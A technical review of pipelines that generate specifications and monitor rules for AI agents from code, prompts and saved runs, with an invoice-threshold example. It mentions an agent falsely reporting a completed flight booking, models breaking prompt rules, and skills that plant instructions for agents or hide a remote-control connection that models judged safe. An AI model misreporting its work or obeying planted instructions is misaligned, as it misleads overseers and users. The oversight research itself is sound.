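# Generating agent specifications and oversight rules from code and sample outputs

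## What the pipeline reads, what it writes and what the document controls

The pipeline uses language-model calls to read an AI agent's source code and saved results from its past runs. It then writes a document that describes the agent and lists the rules the agent must follow. People may read this as ordinary documentation, but a second program may also load it and use it to check the agent's work. In that case, an error in the document can cause a wrong decision about a payment or a customer record. There are few direct tests of the whole pipeline. Much of what researchers know about its parts comes from work on ordinary software, so it matters whether each finding concerns agents or ordinary code.

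### Agents, rules, traces and monitors

An *agent* is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, usually by calling tools, which are functions that do things like search a database, send an email or release a payment. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, uses nearly the same definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 deployed products, reports that the term has no settled meaning and applies a stricter standard. It includes only products that can make at least three tool calls unaided and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. A program that takes every invoice through the same nine steps would not meet that standard, but it is still an agent under the broader definition, and companies most often want written rules for agents of this kind.

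Source code is only part of an agent. Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, treats an agent as a model and a harness working together, where the harness is the software that feeds the model inputs and runs its tool calls. *Agents as Software* (Barke and Murali, 2026) describes an agent's "program" as spread across prompts, tools, memories, policies and orchestration logic, some of which the agent may rewrite while it runs. So a pipeline that receives only a refund agent's Python files will miss the refund policy if that policy is in a prompt stored elsewhere.

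An *agent specification* is a document that states what an agent takes in, does, produces and may not do. *Oversight rules* are statements that a person or program uses to judge the agent's actions. For example, Barke and Murali list rules that an agent may not retrieve an order before authenticating the customer and may not delete a resource it does not own. A *monitor* is a program or model that applies such rules to a running agent. The monitor in *Soteria* (2026), a framework for planning and enforcement, blocks a forbidden tool call before it executes. Other monitors inspect the finished result and send it on, correct it or hold it back.

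A *trace* is the step-by-step record of one run. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Evaluate agent workflows*, it includes model calls, tool calls, guardrails (automatic checks on inputs or outputs) and handoffs between agents. *Sample outputs* are the saved results of past runs and may contain much less. A reader can't tell from a file that says "approved, paid" whether the approval came before the payment. Even a full trace may not show whether the task was done. As Anthropic's guide points out, an agent can end its run by saying it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

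### Correct rules and complete sets of rules

Two properties of a set of rules need exact definitions, because the rules can have either one without the other. *I* is the set of runs that the people responsible for the agent would accept, and *A(r)* is the set of runs that rule *r* allows.

- A rule *r* is *correct* if *I* ⊆ *A(r)*. It never rejects a run that those people would accept.
- A set of rules *r*₁, …, *r*ₙ is *complete* if *A(r*₁*)* ∩ … ∩ *A(r*ₙ*)* ⊆ *I*. Any run that gets past all of the rules is one that they would accept.

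Correctness and completeness are each trivial to achieve alone, since a rule that permits everything is correct and a rule that forbids everything is complete. Barke and Murali give a less trivial example, in which an email agent's only rule is to answer each message from a certain sender unless the address accepts no replies. An agent that reads the message, leaks a password and then answers has obeyed the rule. The rule is correct, but the set is incomplete because it has no rule against the leak.

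The difficulty lies in *I*. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) discusses ordinary programs and calls the first property soundness, but the obstacle it identifies applies equally to agents. Only the user can say whether a specification is right, because nobody else knows what the user intended. Researchers therefore use stand-ins. *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026) is a benchmark for postconditions, statements that must hold when a function finishes. It counts a set of postconditions as correct if they hold in every available test, and as complete if they also reject every mutant, a copy of the function with an error introduced by a program. This makes both properties measurable for ordinary code, but it assumes the existing function is correct. That assumption is reasonable in a benchmark but risky for a company whose code contains a mistake.

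### The bootstrap agent in Agent Gym

The clearest published proposal for the full pipeline comes from Google Cloud. Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Gym*, describe a framework that wraps around a company's existing agent, checks its results and corrects known errors, all without changes to the agent's own code. Everything specific to the business sits in two files, which they call the constitution. Experts can write the two files by hand. Alternatively a "bootstrap agent", a chain of language-model steps, can produce them in four stages:

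1. It analyses the agent's source code and extracts the structure of the processing pipeline, the data schemas and the validation logic.
2. It scans sample outputs to find out what the output files look like and which status values occur in them.
3. It writes the *rules book*, a Markdown document in plain language.
4. It produces the *master data*, a domain file in YAML, a text format that both people and programs can read.

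Omran and colleagues give little more detail than this, and they include no prompts for the stages and no format for what passes between them. The pipeline takes the logic from the code and uses the sample outputs mainly for file layouts and labels. None of the four stages is assigned to compare the code with the outputs and report where they differ, and none reads the company's written policy.

The rules book is meant to hold the complete business rules behind the agent's decisions: every validation step, threshold, rejection template and possible outcome. The main program that uses it is the investigation agent, a monitor that judges each case against the book and can halt the processing of a case that scores badly. The component that drafts new correction rules from an expert's comments also uses the book as context. Omran and colleagues want domain experts who would never open the source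 code to read and edit the book too.

The YAML file has eleven sections. Five describe the documents and data: document types, extraction schemas (which fields to pull from a document), taxonomies, the output schema and naming conventions for the agent's output files. Four define the validation pipeline, domain-specific detection logic, rejection templates and default settings. The last two list the fields the framework compares when it scores accuracy and the files it opens when it investigates a case. Every component of the framework reads this file. For instance, the evaluation engine uses it to determine which groups of fields to compare with known correct answers, so users can add a comparison by editing the YAML, without programming.

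By design, the framework treats the agent as a black box, so the components that run alongside it examine only its inputs and outputs. The bootstrap agent is the exception, because its first stage has to read the code. Any information the other components have about the agent's inner logic must therefore come from the rules book and the YAML file, which gives these two files a good deal of control. If the bootstrap agent misreads the code, the error carries over into the standard the monitor uses to judge the agent. Omran and colleagues recognise part of this danger. They warn that the files "wield significant power in critical agents" and ask companies to control who may change them, with an approval process for permanent changes. These controls protect the files against tampering, but a mistake by the bootstrap agent would be in them from the start.

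The files can also remain in use after the agent is replaced. Omran and colleagues suggest that developers use the constitution as a specification for building new agents. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) also argues for working from specification to code. It says reviewers should audit the specification instead of every line of generated code, because an error in the specification spreads to every program generated from it. Taken together, these ideas mean that a bug in today's agent can pass into a document and then into the agent's replacement, where it will look like a requirement.

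**Nobody has reported a test of this pipeline.** Omran and colleagues call the bootstrap agent a "planned automation" and list its absence first among their limitations. Their reference implementation, an open-source invoice processor, uses a rules book and a YAML file that people wrote by hand. It does show that a monitor and a correction engine can run from two such files, in one domain. It provides no evidence on whether a language model can write them accurately. Omran and colleagues also leave open how the pipeline would cope with agents that do not follow the conventions of a standard framework. (Their separate idea of a "Spec-to-Note Gap", a comparison between the original specification and a description that a model writes from the finished system, is likewise a proposal.)

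### Why teams want the automation anyway

The way companies run agents now explains the appeal of generating a specification. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed systems between April and November 2025. They found that 74% of the agents depend mainly on human evaluation and that 75% of teams use no formal benchmarks. Finance and banking was among the leading fields, covering 44% of the systems whose builders named a field (they could name several). The percentages are rough, because many respondents came from the researchers' own professional networks and practice has surely changed since. But people who check outputs by hand need some idea of what a right output is, and many teams have never written that down.

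Writing it down late is harder. Anthropic's guide observes that product requirements turn naturally into test cases early in a project, whereas teams that wait end up "reverse-engineering success criteria from a live system". The bootstrap agent is an attempt to automate that reverse engineering. Staufer and colleagues found a related gap from the outside: for 135 of the 240 safety-related entries in their index, they could find no public information. (Companies may hold internal documents that they do not publish, so this figure says more about transparency than about whether specifications exist.)

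Specifications and rules also need upkeep. *AutoSpec* (2026), which presents a method for revising safety rules, observes that hand-written rules fit the agent at launch but later raise false alarms on harmless work or miss new hazards, while the experts who could repair them are short of time. Omran and colleagues describe the same problem in repairing agents. A domain expert notices a fault and describes it informally, an engineer interprets the description and changes the code, and the expert then checks whether the engineer understood. They also say that hand-written documentation of an agentic system "goes stale immediately". A pipeline that could redraft the document after each change would save a lot of this labour, if people could trust the draft.

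Dantas and colleagues call specification the bottleneck in making agents safe. They cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language kept the right meaning. The figure does not carry over to the bootstrap agent, because they rate most of the field's main findings as very uncertain and because translating a text is a different task from reading code. Still, the result makes fluent output poor evidence that a specification is faithful.

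Google Cloud's *Self-evolving agents*, the announcement of a conference session on Agent Gym, promised case studies from finance workflows in which "undocumented expertise" is critical. This selling point deserves more suspicion than the rest, because the bootstrap agent can recover such expertise from the code only if an engineer happened to put it there. Agent Gym has a separate component for collecting it, in which experts review cases and explain what went wrong.

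### An invoice for exactly 5,000 euros

The pipeline can fail even if every stage works properly. In a hypothetical case, a company uses an agent to pay suppliers, and its policy requires a manager's approval for invoices of 5,000 euros or more. The engineer who wrote the check typed `amount > 5000` instead of `amount >= 5000`. None of the company's 200 saved sample outputs is for exactly 5,000 euros.

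| Invoice amount | Company policy | Agent's code | Sample outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5,000 euros | No approval needed | Pays without approval | Agree with both |
| Exactly 5,000 euros | Approval needed | Pays without approval | None |
| Above 5,000 euros | Approval needed | Asks for approval | Agree with both |

When the bootstrap agent runs on this company, the first stage reads the comparison in the code and reports it accurately. The second stage finds 200 outputs, all consistent with that comparison. The third stage writes into the rules book that invoices above 5,000 euros require a manager's approval, and the fourth puts the same threshold into the YAML file. The threshold in the document is wrong, even though it matches the code and every output on record.

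More samples would not necessarily help. Another output, for exactly 5,000 euros, would show a payment without approval, which matches the code, and the pipeline could treat it as confirmation. The implemented behaviour (what the code and model do) and the intended behaviour (what the company wants) differ only at that amount, and only the policy or a person who knows it can reveal the difference. *Soteria* starts from the written policy instead. A language model drafts specifications from it, and a person then checks clause by clause that each enforceable rule about actions that change data has a counterpart in them. That person would read "5,000 or more" in the policy but would still have to notice that "above 5,000" means something different.

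Stated as a prohibition, the generated threshold is that the agent may not pay an invoice above 5,000 euros without approval. This rule meets the definition of correct, because the company would also reject every run that it rejects. The set of rules does not meet the definition of complete, because it allows an unapproved payment of exactly 5,000 euros.

But a rules book also describes what happens to everything else, and the same pipeline could well add that invoices up to and including 5,000 euros go straight to payment. That sentence is wrong as a rule. Suppose the engineer finds the slip a month later and fixes the code, but nobody updates the rules book. The agent now asks a manager about an invoice for 5,000 euros, as the policy always required, and a monitor using the old book would flag the request as a violation.

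## Reading the agent's source code and prompts

In the invoice example, the bootstrap agent's first stage found the comparison `amount > 5000` and reported it accurately. Omran and colleagues do not explain how that stage would work internally. Other researchers have built tools that do parts of this job, and most of them have checked how often their tools make mistakes. The tools that read an agent's code mainly recover what the agent *can* do. For business rules, such as when an invoice needs approval, the nearest evidence on reading code comes from ordinary software.

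### What a reader can find in the files

*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) works through a program of about 25 lines that defines two agents in the style of OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software framework for building agents. A research agent can search the web and hand its work to an operations agent, which can send email.

The tools are the easiest part to recover. Developers register each tool in a fixed way, here with a marker line above the search function and a standard constructor for the email tool, so a program can list them. Each agent's definition specifies which tools that agent may call. The code also shows permissions. The email tool has the setting `require_approval="always"`, so every email needs approval before it is sent. Data flows are harder to trace. Both agents share one stored session, so anything the research agent saves there can reach the operations agent and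 end up in an email, even though no ordinary function call passes it between them. The definitions also contain each agent's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before any request.

Validation steps and output formats are usually in more conventional code. In the invoice agent, the comparison with 5,000 shows the condition, the threshold and what the program does in each case. A schema, which lists a record's fields and their types, shows the output format. If there is no schema, a reader can find the format in the statements that write the file.

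The code and prompts don't show what the agent will do in a given run, because the model picks its tools while the program runs. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from the code whether the research agent will search or hand over, or whether an email will follow, so they record every path the program permits. Likewise, a specification drafted from code can state that the agent can send email after approval, but not that it usually does.

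### Static analysis and a model's reading

*Static analysis* uses a program to trace each value through code, from where it enters to where it ends up, without running the code. A language model reads the same files more as a person would, including names and comments. Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *ACaM*, argue that the two methods have complementary weaknesses. Static analysis can establish that one branch depends on `user.role` and another on `user.lang`, but it cannot tell that only the branch on the role controls a privilege. A model can, but it loses intermediate steps on long chains of function calls and tends to accept tool descriptions as true.

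ACaM combines the two methods. It uses static analysis wherever that can settle a question, and the model's output can't override the result. The running example is a small agent with two tools. `get_news` fetches headlines and `sync_prefs` saves the user's preferences.

1. ACaM finds the tools and every channel through which data enters or leaves a function, such as shared variables, files, network calls and environment variables (settings that a program receives from the machine it runs on).
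2. Fixed rules label each channel public, internal or secret. The model proposes labels too, and ACaM keeps the stricter of the two, so the model can raise a label but never lower it.
3. Static analysis follows the data. `get_news` reads an access token and stores it in a shared dictionary, whose label rises to secret. `sync_prefs` sends the whole dictionary to a preferences server.
4. For each tool, ACaM fills in a form with 19 fixed properties, for instance whether the tool reads secrets, writes files or runs generated code. Static analysis locks every answer that the tool's own code settles. The model fills in the others and sees the locked answers marked as final.
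5. ACaM works out the answers that depend on other tools. `sync_prefs` leaks a secret only if `get_news` puts one in the dictionary, which it does, so the answer becomes yes.

Step 4 uses the model to judge the purpose of sending the data. `get_news` also sends the token over the network, but to a news service that needs it for authentication, whereas the preferences server has no use for it. Anything that neither method can resolve stays "unknown" and is never marked "safe", a rule worth copying in any generated specification.

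Santra and colleagues tested the method on 24 Python agents whose properties they had annotated by hand. They report F1, which combines precision (how many reported answers are right) with recall (how many of the true answers the tool finds) and equals 1 for a perfect result. The full pipeline scored 0.983, static analysis alone 0.934 and a model alone 0.814. The last figure favours the model, because it uses the best of 12 combinations of model and prompt for each agent. With a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the full pipeline still scored 0.952. So dividing the work between static analysis and a model seems to matter more than which model is used.

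The test set of 24 agents is less varied than its size suggests, because ten are real programs and the other 14 are copies of them in which the researchers hid a leak. On the ten unmodified programs, the model contributed little, since removing it lowered F1 only from 0.973 to 0.944.

In a second test, on the 14 altered copies, a model working alone usually named the secret and the place where it left the agent, but it failed to give the full path between them 40% of the time, compared with 7% for ACaM. The path matters for oversight because a rule against sending credentials to the preferences server is hard to write or repair if nobody knows that the credentials travel through a shared dictionary.

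The ban on overruling has a drawback, since static analysis can be wrong too. When Santra and colleagues ran ACaM on 43 unmodified agents to look for security weaknesses, two of the agents produced 85% of the false alarms, mainly because a few rules for classifying data channels were too broad. A separate model had to filter out those alarms afterwards.

### Dependency graphs for 5,399 programs

AgentFlow, Wang and colleagues' tool, analyses code in less depth than ACaM but at a larger scale. It turns a program into a graph whose nodes are agents, prompts, models, tools, memory stores and control policies such as approval steps. The edges show which parts belong together, where control can pass and where information can travel. AgentFlow builds the graph by recognising 143 constructs from five agent frameworks. Wang and colleagues ran it on 5,399 Python projects from GitHub, with a median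 time of about 14 seconds per project.

On a sample of 60 projects, AgentFlow recovered a median of 17 nodes and 28 edges. Neither of two existing tools recovered more than 4 nodes or 2 edges. These counts don't measure accuracy, and Wang and colleagues publish no error rate for the graphs. The closest evidence on accuracy comes from their audit of one use of AgentFlow, a search for agents in which text from a prompt can reach a sensitive tool. Of 100 reports they checked by hand, 73 were real risks. In 25 of the 27 false reports, AgentFlow had traced a real path but misjudged the tool at the end of it, for example by treating a read-only database query as dangerous. Getting the connection right but misjudging what the tool does fits the account of static analysis in *ACaM*.

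They also inspected 100 agents that had powerful tools but that AgentFlow had not flagged, and found nine risks it had missed. The main causes included custom wrappers around commands and tools attached while the program runs. This matters for Agent Gym because Omran and colleagues leave open how their pipeline would handle agents that ignore a framework's conventions. If a company built its invoice agent in its own way, a tool like AgentFlow will probably miss more risks than it does in code that follows those conventions.

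### Rules that the prompt states outright

Developers write some rules as instructions to the model, so these rules never appear in program logic. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, which extracts such rules from the system prompt and the tool schemas (the formal lists of each tool's parameters). AgentPex does not read source code. It prompts a model to extract only concrete, checkable rules stated directly in the text, and to return nothing if there are none.

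The extracted policy rules fall into four groups: how the agent must respond, the order in which it must act, which sequences of tool calls it may never make, and what values a tool will accept. For an airline's customer-service agent, AgentPex found 68 rules on responses and 36 on order. One rule forbids subjective recommendations, and another requires the agent to make one tool call at a time and not to write to the customer in the same message.

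Sharma and colleagues checked the extraction by hand on a telecom agent. Nine of ten sampled rules fully matched the prompt, and nine of ten sampled passages from the prompt appeared in the rules. These samples are so small that the 95% confidence interval for each error rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%.

In the single faulty rule, the model had dropped the condition. Suppose a prompt contains the instruction "refuse refunds on tickets that the passenger has already used", and the model extracts only "refuse refunds". A monitor applying that rule would reject refunds that the airline wants to pay. A reviewer who checks only that the rule's words appear in the prompt would miss the error, because they all do.

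Restricting the model to explicit rules keeps out guesses, but it also leaves out whatever the prompt's author took for granted. If the only instruction in the invoice agent's prompt were to follow the approval process, AgentPex would miss the threshold, which is in the code.

### Making the model quote its evidence

A model's output is easier to check if the model has to show its source. A *source link* is a pointer from a rule to the line of code, output or policy text that supports it. In *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, Wu, Li and Liu (2026) accepted a model's output only if it quoted its source. They studied skills, which are packages of code and written instructions that people install to extend an agent, so their results apply to components of agents, not whole agents.

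Their method compares two sets drawn from a fixed list of 29 capabilities. *D* is the set that a skill's description declares, and *A* is the set that its code and instructions contain. The capabilities in *A* \ *D* are undisclosed, and those in *D* \ *A* are promised but missing. Programs extract what they can from structured files and code, and a language model reads the prose. Three filters then apply to the model's claims:

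- If the model merely repeats the list of categories from its own prompt, the filter discards the answer.
- Each claimed capability needs a quoted passage that a program can find in the skill's text. Differences in spacing and capital letters don't matter, but an added or missing word leads to rejection.
- High-risk claims, such as access to credentials, also need suitable keywords near the quotation.

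The quotation filter removed 5.7% of the capabilities that the model claimed, including some true ones that it had misquoted. Two other models, neither used in the extraction, upheld 61.1% of the remaining capability claims in a sample of 69 skills. One upheld 73.7% and the other 48.5%, so the result depends partly on which model is judging. Two human annotators, one of them an author of the paper, reviewed 150 mismatches between description and implementation. In the 122 cases where both could decide, they found that the evidence supported between 87.7% and 97.5% of the claims.

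These checks used different samples and questions, so the two figures don't contradict each other. But a claim can be doubtful even when its quotation is real. The filter proves only that the passage exists, so someone still has to judge whether it supports the rule. The model judges also upheld more of the claims drawn from code (74.8%) than of those drawn from written instructions (64.6%), which is a reason to mark in a generated document whether each rule comes from code or instructions.

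### Business rules, tested on ordinary software

A list of capabilities can show that an agent is able to pay a supplier, but the company also needs rules for when the agent must ask first. Korn, Bartel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code*, tested a task closer to writing such rules. They had a language model, GPT-5.4 mini, write requirements for two ordinary programs of roughly 24,000 and 28,000 lines: a students' driver-hiring application and the desktop client of Mattermost, a messaging service.

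The pipeline resembles what a bootstrap agent might do. One model call receives a few random sections of code and writes a single requirement, with its reasons and the files and functions involved. A second call searches the whole codebase for evidence for or against the requirement. A third identifies the exact lines that implement it, and a doctoral student reads those lines and decides whether the program meets the requirement. Each program had three evaluators, who worked for an hour each, and the evaluations covered 188 requirements. The model had written 114 of these as plain descriptions of what the program does.

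The evaluators agreed in 107 of the 114 cases, which gives an implementation accuracy (precision) of 93.9% and a hallucination rate of 6.1%. Six of the seven failures came from the students' program. Korn and colleagues suggest that well-maintained code gives the model clearer evidence, though two programs are too few to establish that.

A control group in the same study makes the 6.1% harder to trust. The researchers also asked the model for requirements that the code did *not* clearly implement, and it wrote 41. The published precision and recall imply that the evaluators judged about 38 of these to be implemented. (The paper's introduction gives the share as 73.8%, but that is the recall.) Korn and colleagues conclude that the model failed to follow the instruction, which may well be right. But the evaluators, who saw only the lines that the system had selected for them, may also have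 too readily accepted requirements as implemented. In that case, the true hallucination rate is higher than 6.1%. The study also did not count the requirements that the model missed, so it does not measure completeness.

The model also made wording errors in 24.5% of the 155 requirements it should have written cleanly, such as ambiguity or several demands in one sentence. One requirement for Mattermost covers both marking a lost download as deleted and opening the download folder. If a program does only one of these, a monitor can't clearly judge whether it meets the requirement.

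de Macedo and da Costa (2026), in *Reversa*, take on a harder version of the problem, old systems whose rules nobody has written down. Their framework splits the reading among several model-driven roles. One maps the files and entry points, another analyses the modules, and a "detective" extracts business rules, permissions and exceptions. Further roles describe the architecture, write the specification and review it. Every relevant claim should point to a file, a database query or some other piece of evidence, and it carries a mark that separates confirmed claims from inferred ones. Where the evidence runs out, the framework records a gap for a person to fill.

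This is probably the best template here for a rules book, but the evidence for it is thin. In a single case study, Reversa produced 517 claims and 10 gaps during the migration of a cash-machine program from COBOL to Go. Those numbers measure how much it wrote, and the confidence marks come from the pipeline itself. De Macedo and da Costa report that they did not complete the final comparison of the old and new programs, which would have tested whether the claims were true.

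### Behaviour that is not in the repository

An agent's code often contains nothing about the model that makes its decisions except the model's name. Sharma and colleagues ran three models as customer-service agents under the same system prompts, one for each type of business. The airline prompt includes a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. Across 140 to 144 recorded runs per model, their automated judge counted 449 breaches of this rule by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 29 by GPT-4.1 and none by o4-mini. But only o4-mini skipped a required identity check, which it did seven times. These models are old, and newer ones will behave differently. Still, a pipeline that read only the prompts and code would have written the same document for all three, which would have described their instructions accurately but misrepresented how at least one of them behaved.

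Reading source code can also miss risks that depend on deployment settings. One of the security holes that Santra and colleagues exploited depends on the installed version of DSPy, a framework for building programs on language models. Up to version 2.5, its Python interpreter runs generated code inside the agent's own process. Later versions isolate that code, which makes the same line of source code much less dangerous. ACaM also cannot tell which file a path names when the program assembles the path at run time, so it labels the contents internal by default and can miss a secret. It does not cover tools on remote servers, because their code is elsewhere.

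The invoice agent could easily have this problem. If its check compared the amount with a setting called `APPROVAL_LIMIT`, a rule based on the repository could refer only to "the configured limit". A model might fill in 5,000 from an example settings file, and the result would look as precise as a number from the live system. The pipeline should leave the value blank and request it.

### Comments and descriptions that mislead

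Source files also contain misleading text. *ACaM* opens with a tool called `get_weather`, which is described as returning a forecast. The function does return one, but it also reads a credentials file and sends its contents out in a web request. An agent's model receives only the description. A pipeline that summarises tools from their descriptions would likewise leave the credentials access and the web request out of the specification.

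How often descriptions and code diverge depends on what counts as a mismatch. Earlier studies that Santra and colleagues cite found divergence in 10% to 13% of cases among tools built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Wu and colleagues found at least one mismatch in 80.0% of 49,943 skills, but they count much more broadly, including capabilities that a skill declares but never uses. Their classifier attributed 81.1% of the mismatches it labelled to accidental oversight and 18.9% to bad intent. They did not validate those labels, so the split is only a rough guide, but descriptions are unreliable evidence of what code does even when nobody means to deceive.

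Giving a model the code as well does not always help. One skill in the same study is described as a slide editor, but a line in its 38-kilobyte script decodes a hidden string and opens a remote-control connection to an outside server every 30 seconds. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the skill safe despite having the code and a list of suspicious findings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged it safe, on the grounds that editing slides required the decoding and code execution. A fixed rule overrode the verdict because the program analysis had found an encoded string feeding into code execution. On a benchmark of 906 skills, this combination detected malicious ones with an F1 of 0.949, compared with 0.812 for the same model reading each skill in a single pass. It still missed 16 of the 44 real-world malicious skills.

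Comments deserve the same suspicion, though the evidence is more indirect. de Macedo and da Costa cite an experiment by Macke and Doyle in which incorrect documentation harmed language models' understanding of code, while missing documentation did not necessarily. If the invoice agent's code had the comment "manager approves 5,000 and up" above `amount > 5000`, a model might report the comment as the behaviour. Its report would happen to match the company's policy but would miss that the code excludes an amount of exactly 5,000. Korn and colleagues guarded against this by telling their line-finding model not to accept comments as evidence that the program implements a requirement.

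Some text in source files is written to instruct agents. Wu and colleagues describe a skill, supposedly a messaging add-on, whose metadata includes an instruction to use it for every user question. A bootstrap agent that loads such a file to summarise it also reads the instruction, and could write it into the rules book as a requirement. A safer first step, which ACaM takes, is to work out what a tool can do from its code without trusting its description. The pipeline could then compare the result with the description and show any difference to a person, a step that ACaM does not include.

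## Learning from sample outputs and traces

Saved runs show some of what an agent did, out of everything its source code lets it do. Agent Gym's bootstrap agent would take little more than file layouts and status values from those runs, but a pipeline could learn more. For example, if every large payment in 200 saved results lists an approver's name, a model could turn that pattern into a rule. How much to trust the rule depends mostly on how many runs there are and who picked them.

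### Proposing rules and discarding them

Suppose each of the invoice agent's 200 outputs has the fields `amount`, `currency`, `status` and `approved_by`. A pipeline can generalise from them as follows:

1. It looks for whatever recurs, such as fields that are always filled in, values from a short list, or actions that always come in the same order.
2. It proposes a candidate rule for each regularity, for instance "the currency is always EUR" or "if the amount is above 5,000, `approved_by` is not empty".
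3. It checks every candidate against all the records and drops those that a record contradicts. One invoice in Swiss francs is enough to remove the currency rule.

The surviving candidate rules fit the samples but may not hold for other payments. If all 200 invoices come from the company's German office, the rule that payments are in euros also survives, and a monitor applying it would stop the first payment in francs. The samples also can't determine the exact approval threshold. If the largest payment without an approver was 4,870 euros and the smallest with one was 5,120, any threshold between those amounts fits. A model that writes "5,000" has taken the number from the code or guessed a round number.

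The precedent for this procedure is Daikon, a tool for ordinary software that Ernst and colleagues described in 2007. It infers *invariants*, conditions that held at a particular point in a program every time it ran. Daikon takes its candidates from a fixed library of templates and checks them against a recorded trace. It needs extra machinery to avoid pointless candidates, such as comparisons between unrelated variables. *Template-Free Dynamic Invariant Detection* (2026) presents Oca, which still checks candidates against executions but gets them from a language model. But Oca has to run these candidates as code, and they may alter the program's state or never finish.

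*SemLoc* (2026), a paper on locating bugs, compares Daikon's invariants with constraints written by language models. Daikon inferred 78 invariants per program from passing tests only, while the models wrote 3.4 constraints. Ranking lines of code by nearby violations put the faulty line first in 3.8% of programs when using Daikon's invariants and in 32.2% when using the models' constraints. The comparison is uneven because the models also saw the failing tests. But the paper's explanation, that Daikon "can only generalize what the passing runs did", also applies to a pipeline that reads saved outputs. *Quokka* (2025) criticizes earlier research for grading models' invariants against Daikon's, which may themselves be wrong.

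### Learning the order of actions

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on recurring orders of action in agents. It reduces each trace to a sequence of action names, such as search, edit and execute, and maps which action directly followed which. The map has one state per action, plus a starting state. It omits any transition that occurs exactly once in the whole collection, unless that transition is the only way out of a state.

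On twelve public datasets, the maps had 7 to 43 states and could replay almost every step of held-out traces. On the datasets where the researchers tested it, the maps also rejected at least 99.9% of shuffled sequences, so they capture something about order. In a customer-service benchmark, a single map built from four models' traces fitted all four perfectly. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the order of actions more than the model does. Sharma and colleagues found large differences in rule-breaking between models with the same prompts, but the two findings are compatible because two models can take the same steps with very different frequencies.

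Such a map has a serious gap as a source of oversight rules because it determines which actions are allowed from the last action alone. For example, the invoice agent might read, log and pay small invoices, but read large ones, get approval, and then log and pay them. The map would allow payment after any logging step, so it would accept a large payment that skipped approval. It also contains no amounts, so it can't distinguish large payments from small ones. Dropping transitions that occur only once removes odd digressions, but it would also remove a legitimate emergency procedure that the agent had used once, and a monitor would flag the next use.

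Learning from traces also has a theoretical limit, because traces contain only examples of what the agent did and none of what it would never do. Cho and colleagues cite a 1967 result by Gold that no method can, in general, identify the true set of behaviours from positive examples alone, however many there are.

### What 200 samples can rule out

None of the 200 saved outputs in the invoice example is for exactly 5,000 euros. If such invoices make up a share *p* of all invoices, and the samples are independent, the chance that *n* samples all miss them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest share that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

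(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For *n* = 200, the result is 1.49%. If a company processes 10,000 invoices a year, up to about 150 could be for exactly 5,000 euros, and a sample of 200 might still contain none.

| Independent samples without the case | Largest plausible share (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
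| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

*Insights Generator* (2026) describes a system for finding patterns in large collections of agent traces. As a rule of thumb, its prompt tells the model not to generalise from fewer than 20 traces in a comparison, and to label its confidence as high when there are more than 100. Those cut-offs may suit patterns that appear in the traces, but a case that appears in none of 100 traces could still occur in 3% of runs.

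Catching many rare cases at once takes more samples than catching one. Cho and colleagues show that the chance of missing at least one of *r* transitions in *N* traces is at most *r*(1 − *p*)ᴺ, where *p* is the share of traces that contain the rarest transition. For a coding agent with 51 transitions, each present in at least 1% of traces, about 693 independent traces give a 95% chance of seeing all of them, compared with about 300 for a single such transition. The bound counts a transition as found after one appearance, but their filter could still discard a transition seen only once.

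These numbers hold only if the samples were drawn at random from the agent's real work. A folder of sample outputs may instead hold runs from a demonstration, test cases that the developers thought of, or only the runs that went well. The 3/*n* rule then gives no assurance about live invoices. The same misunderstanding can also cause both a bug and a choice of samples that hides it. An engineer who wrote the wrong comparison because they think of the policy as "above 5,000" will probably test invoices for 3,000 and 8,000 euros and leave out the one that would reveal the bug.

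Samples can also resemble one another. Two hundred invoices from one supplier in one week provide far less information than 200 drawn from across the year. Cho and colleagues found that dependence between traces raised the number of traces needed by about 11% on average in public research datasets, but the increase could be much larger for a company's folder.

Deliberately chosen samples can also help. One invoice for exactly 5,000 euros that a tester adds is more useful here than thousands of random ones. The pipeline can't determine from the files which kind of folder it has, so somebody should specify this, and the generated document should give the number and origin of the samples behind each rule.

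### EvalAgent and the value of traces

If a model already has the code, do traces improve what it writes? Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, tested this on agents. Their system, EvalAgent, reads an agent's code and traces and writes a program that scores the agent's runs. Its task is close to the bootstrap agent's, because it must work out what good behaviour would be, but its product is scoring code, not a rules book. It has six stages:

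1. **Planning.** EvalAgent reads the code and traces and writes a plan with a description of the agent, a few metrics and some test scenarios.
2. **Test cases.** It writes inputs, each with the behaviour it expects.
3. **Instrumentation.** It adds a few lines to the agent's code so that the agent records traces.
4. **Trace collection.** It runs the test cases and keeps the tool calls, inputs, outputs and timings.
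5. **Code generation.** It turns the plan into a scoring program, which can combine fixed checks with a language model acting as judge.
6. **Reporting.** It summarises the scores, the causes of failures and possible improvements.

At each stage, EvalAgent loads "evaluation skills", which are written instructions, code templates and up-to-date documentation for the software libraries it uses. The benchmark has 20 agents from 14 fields, most of them small, with a mean of 957 lines of code. Each agent comes with two requests, a generic one (roughly "evaluate this agent") and a specific one, giving 40 attempts per combination of method and model. All methods that use traces received the same ones, collected in advance, so the experiments mainly test planning and code generation.

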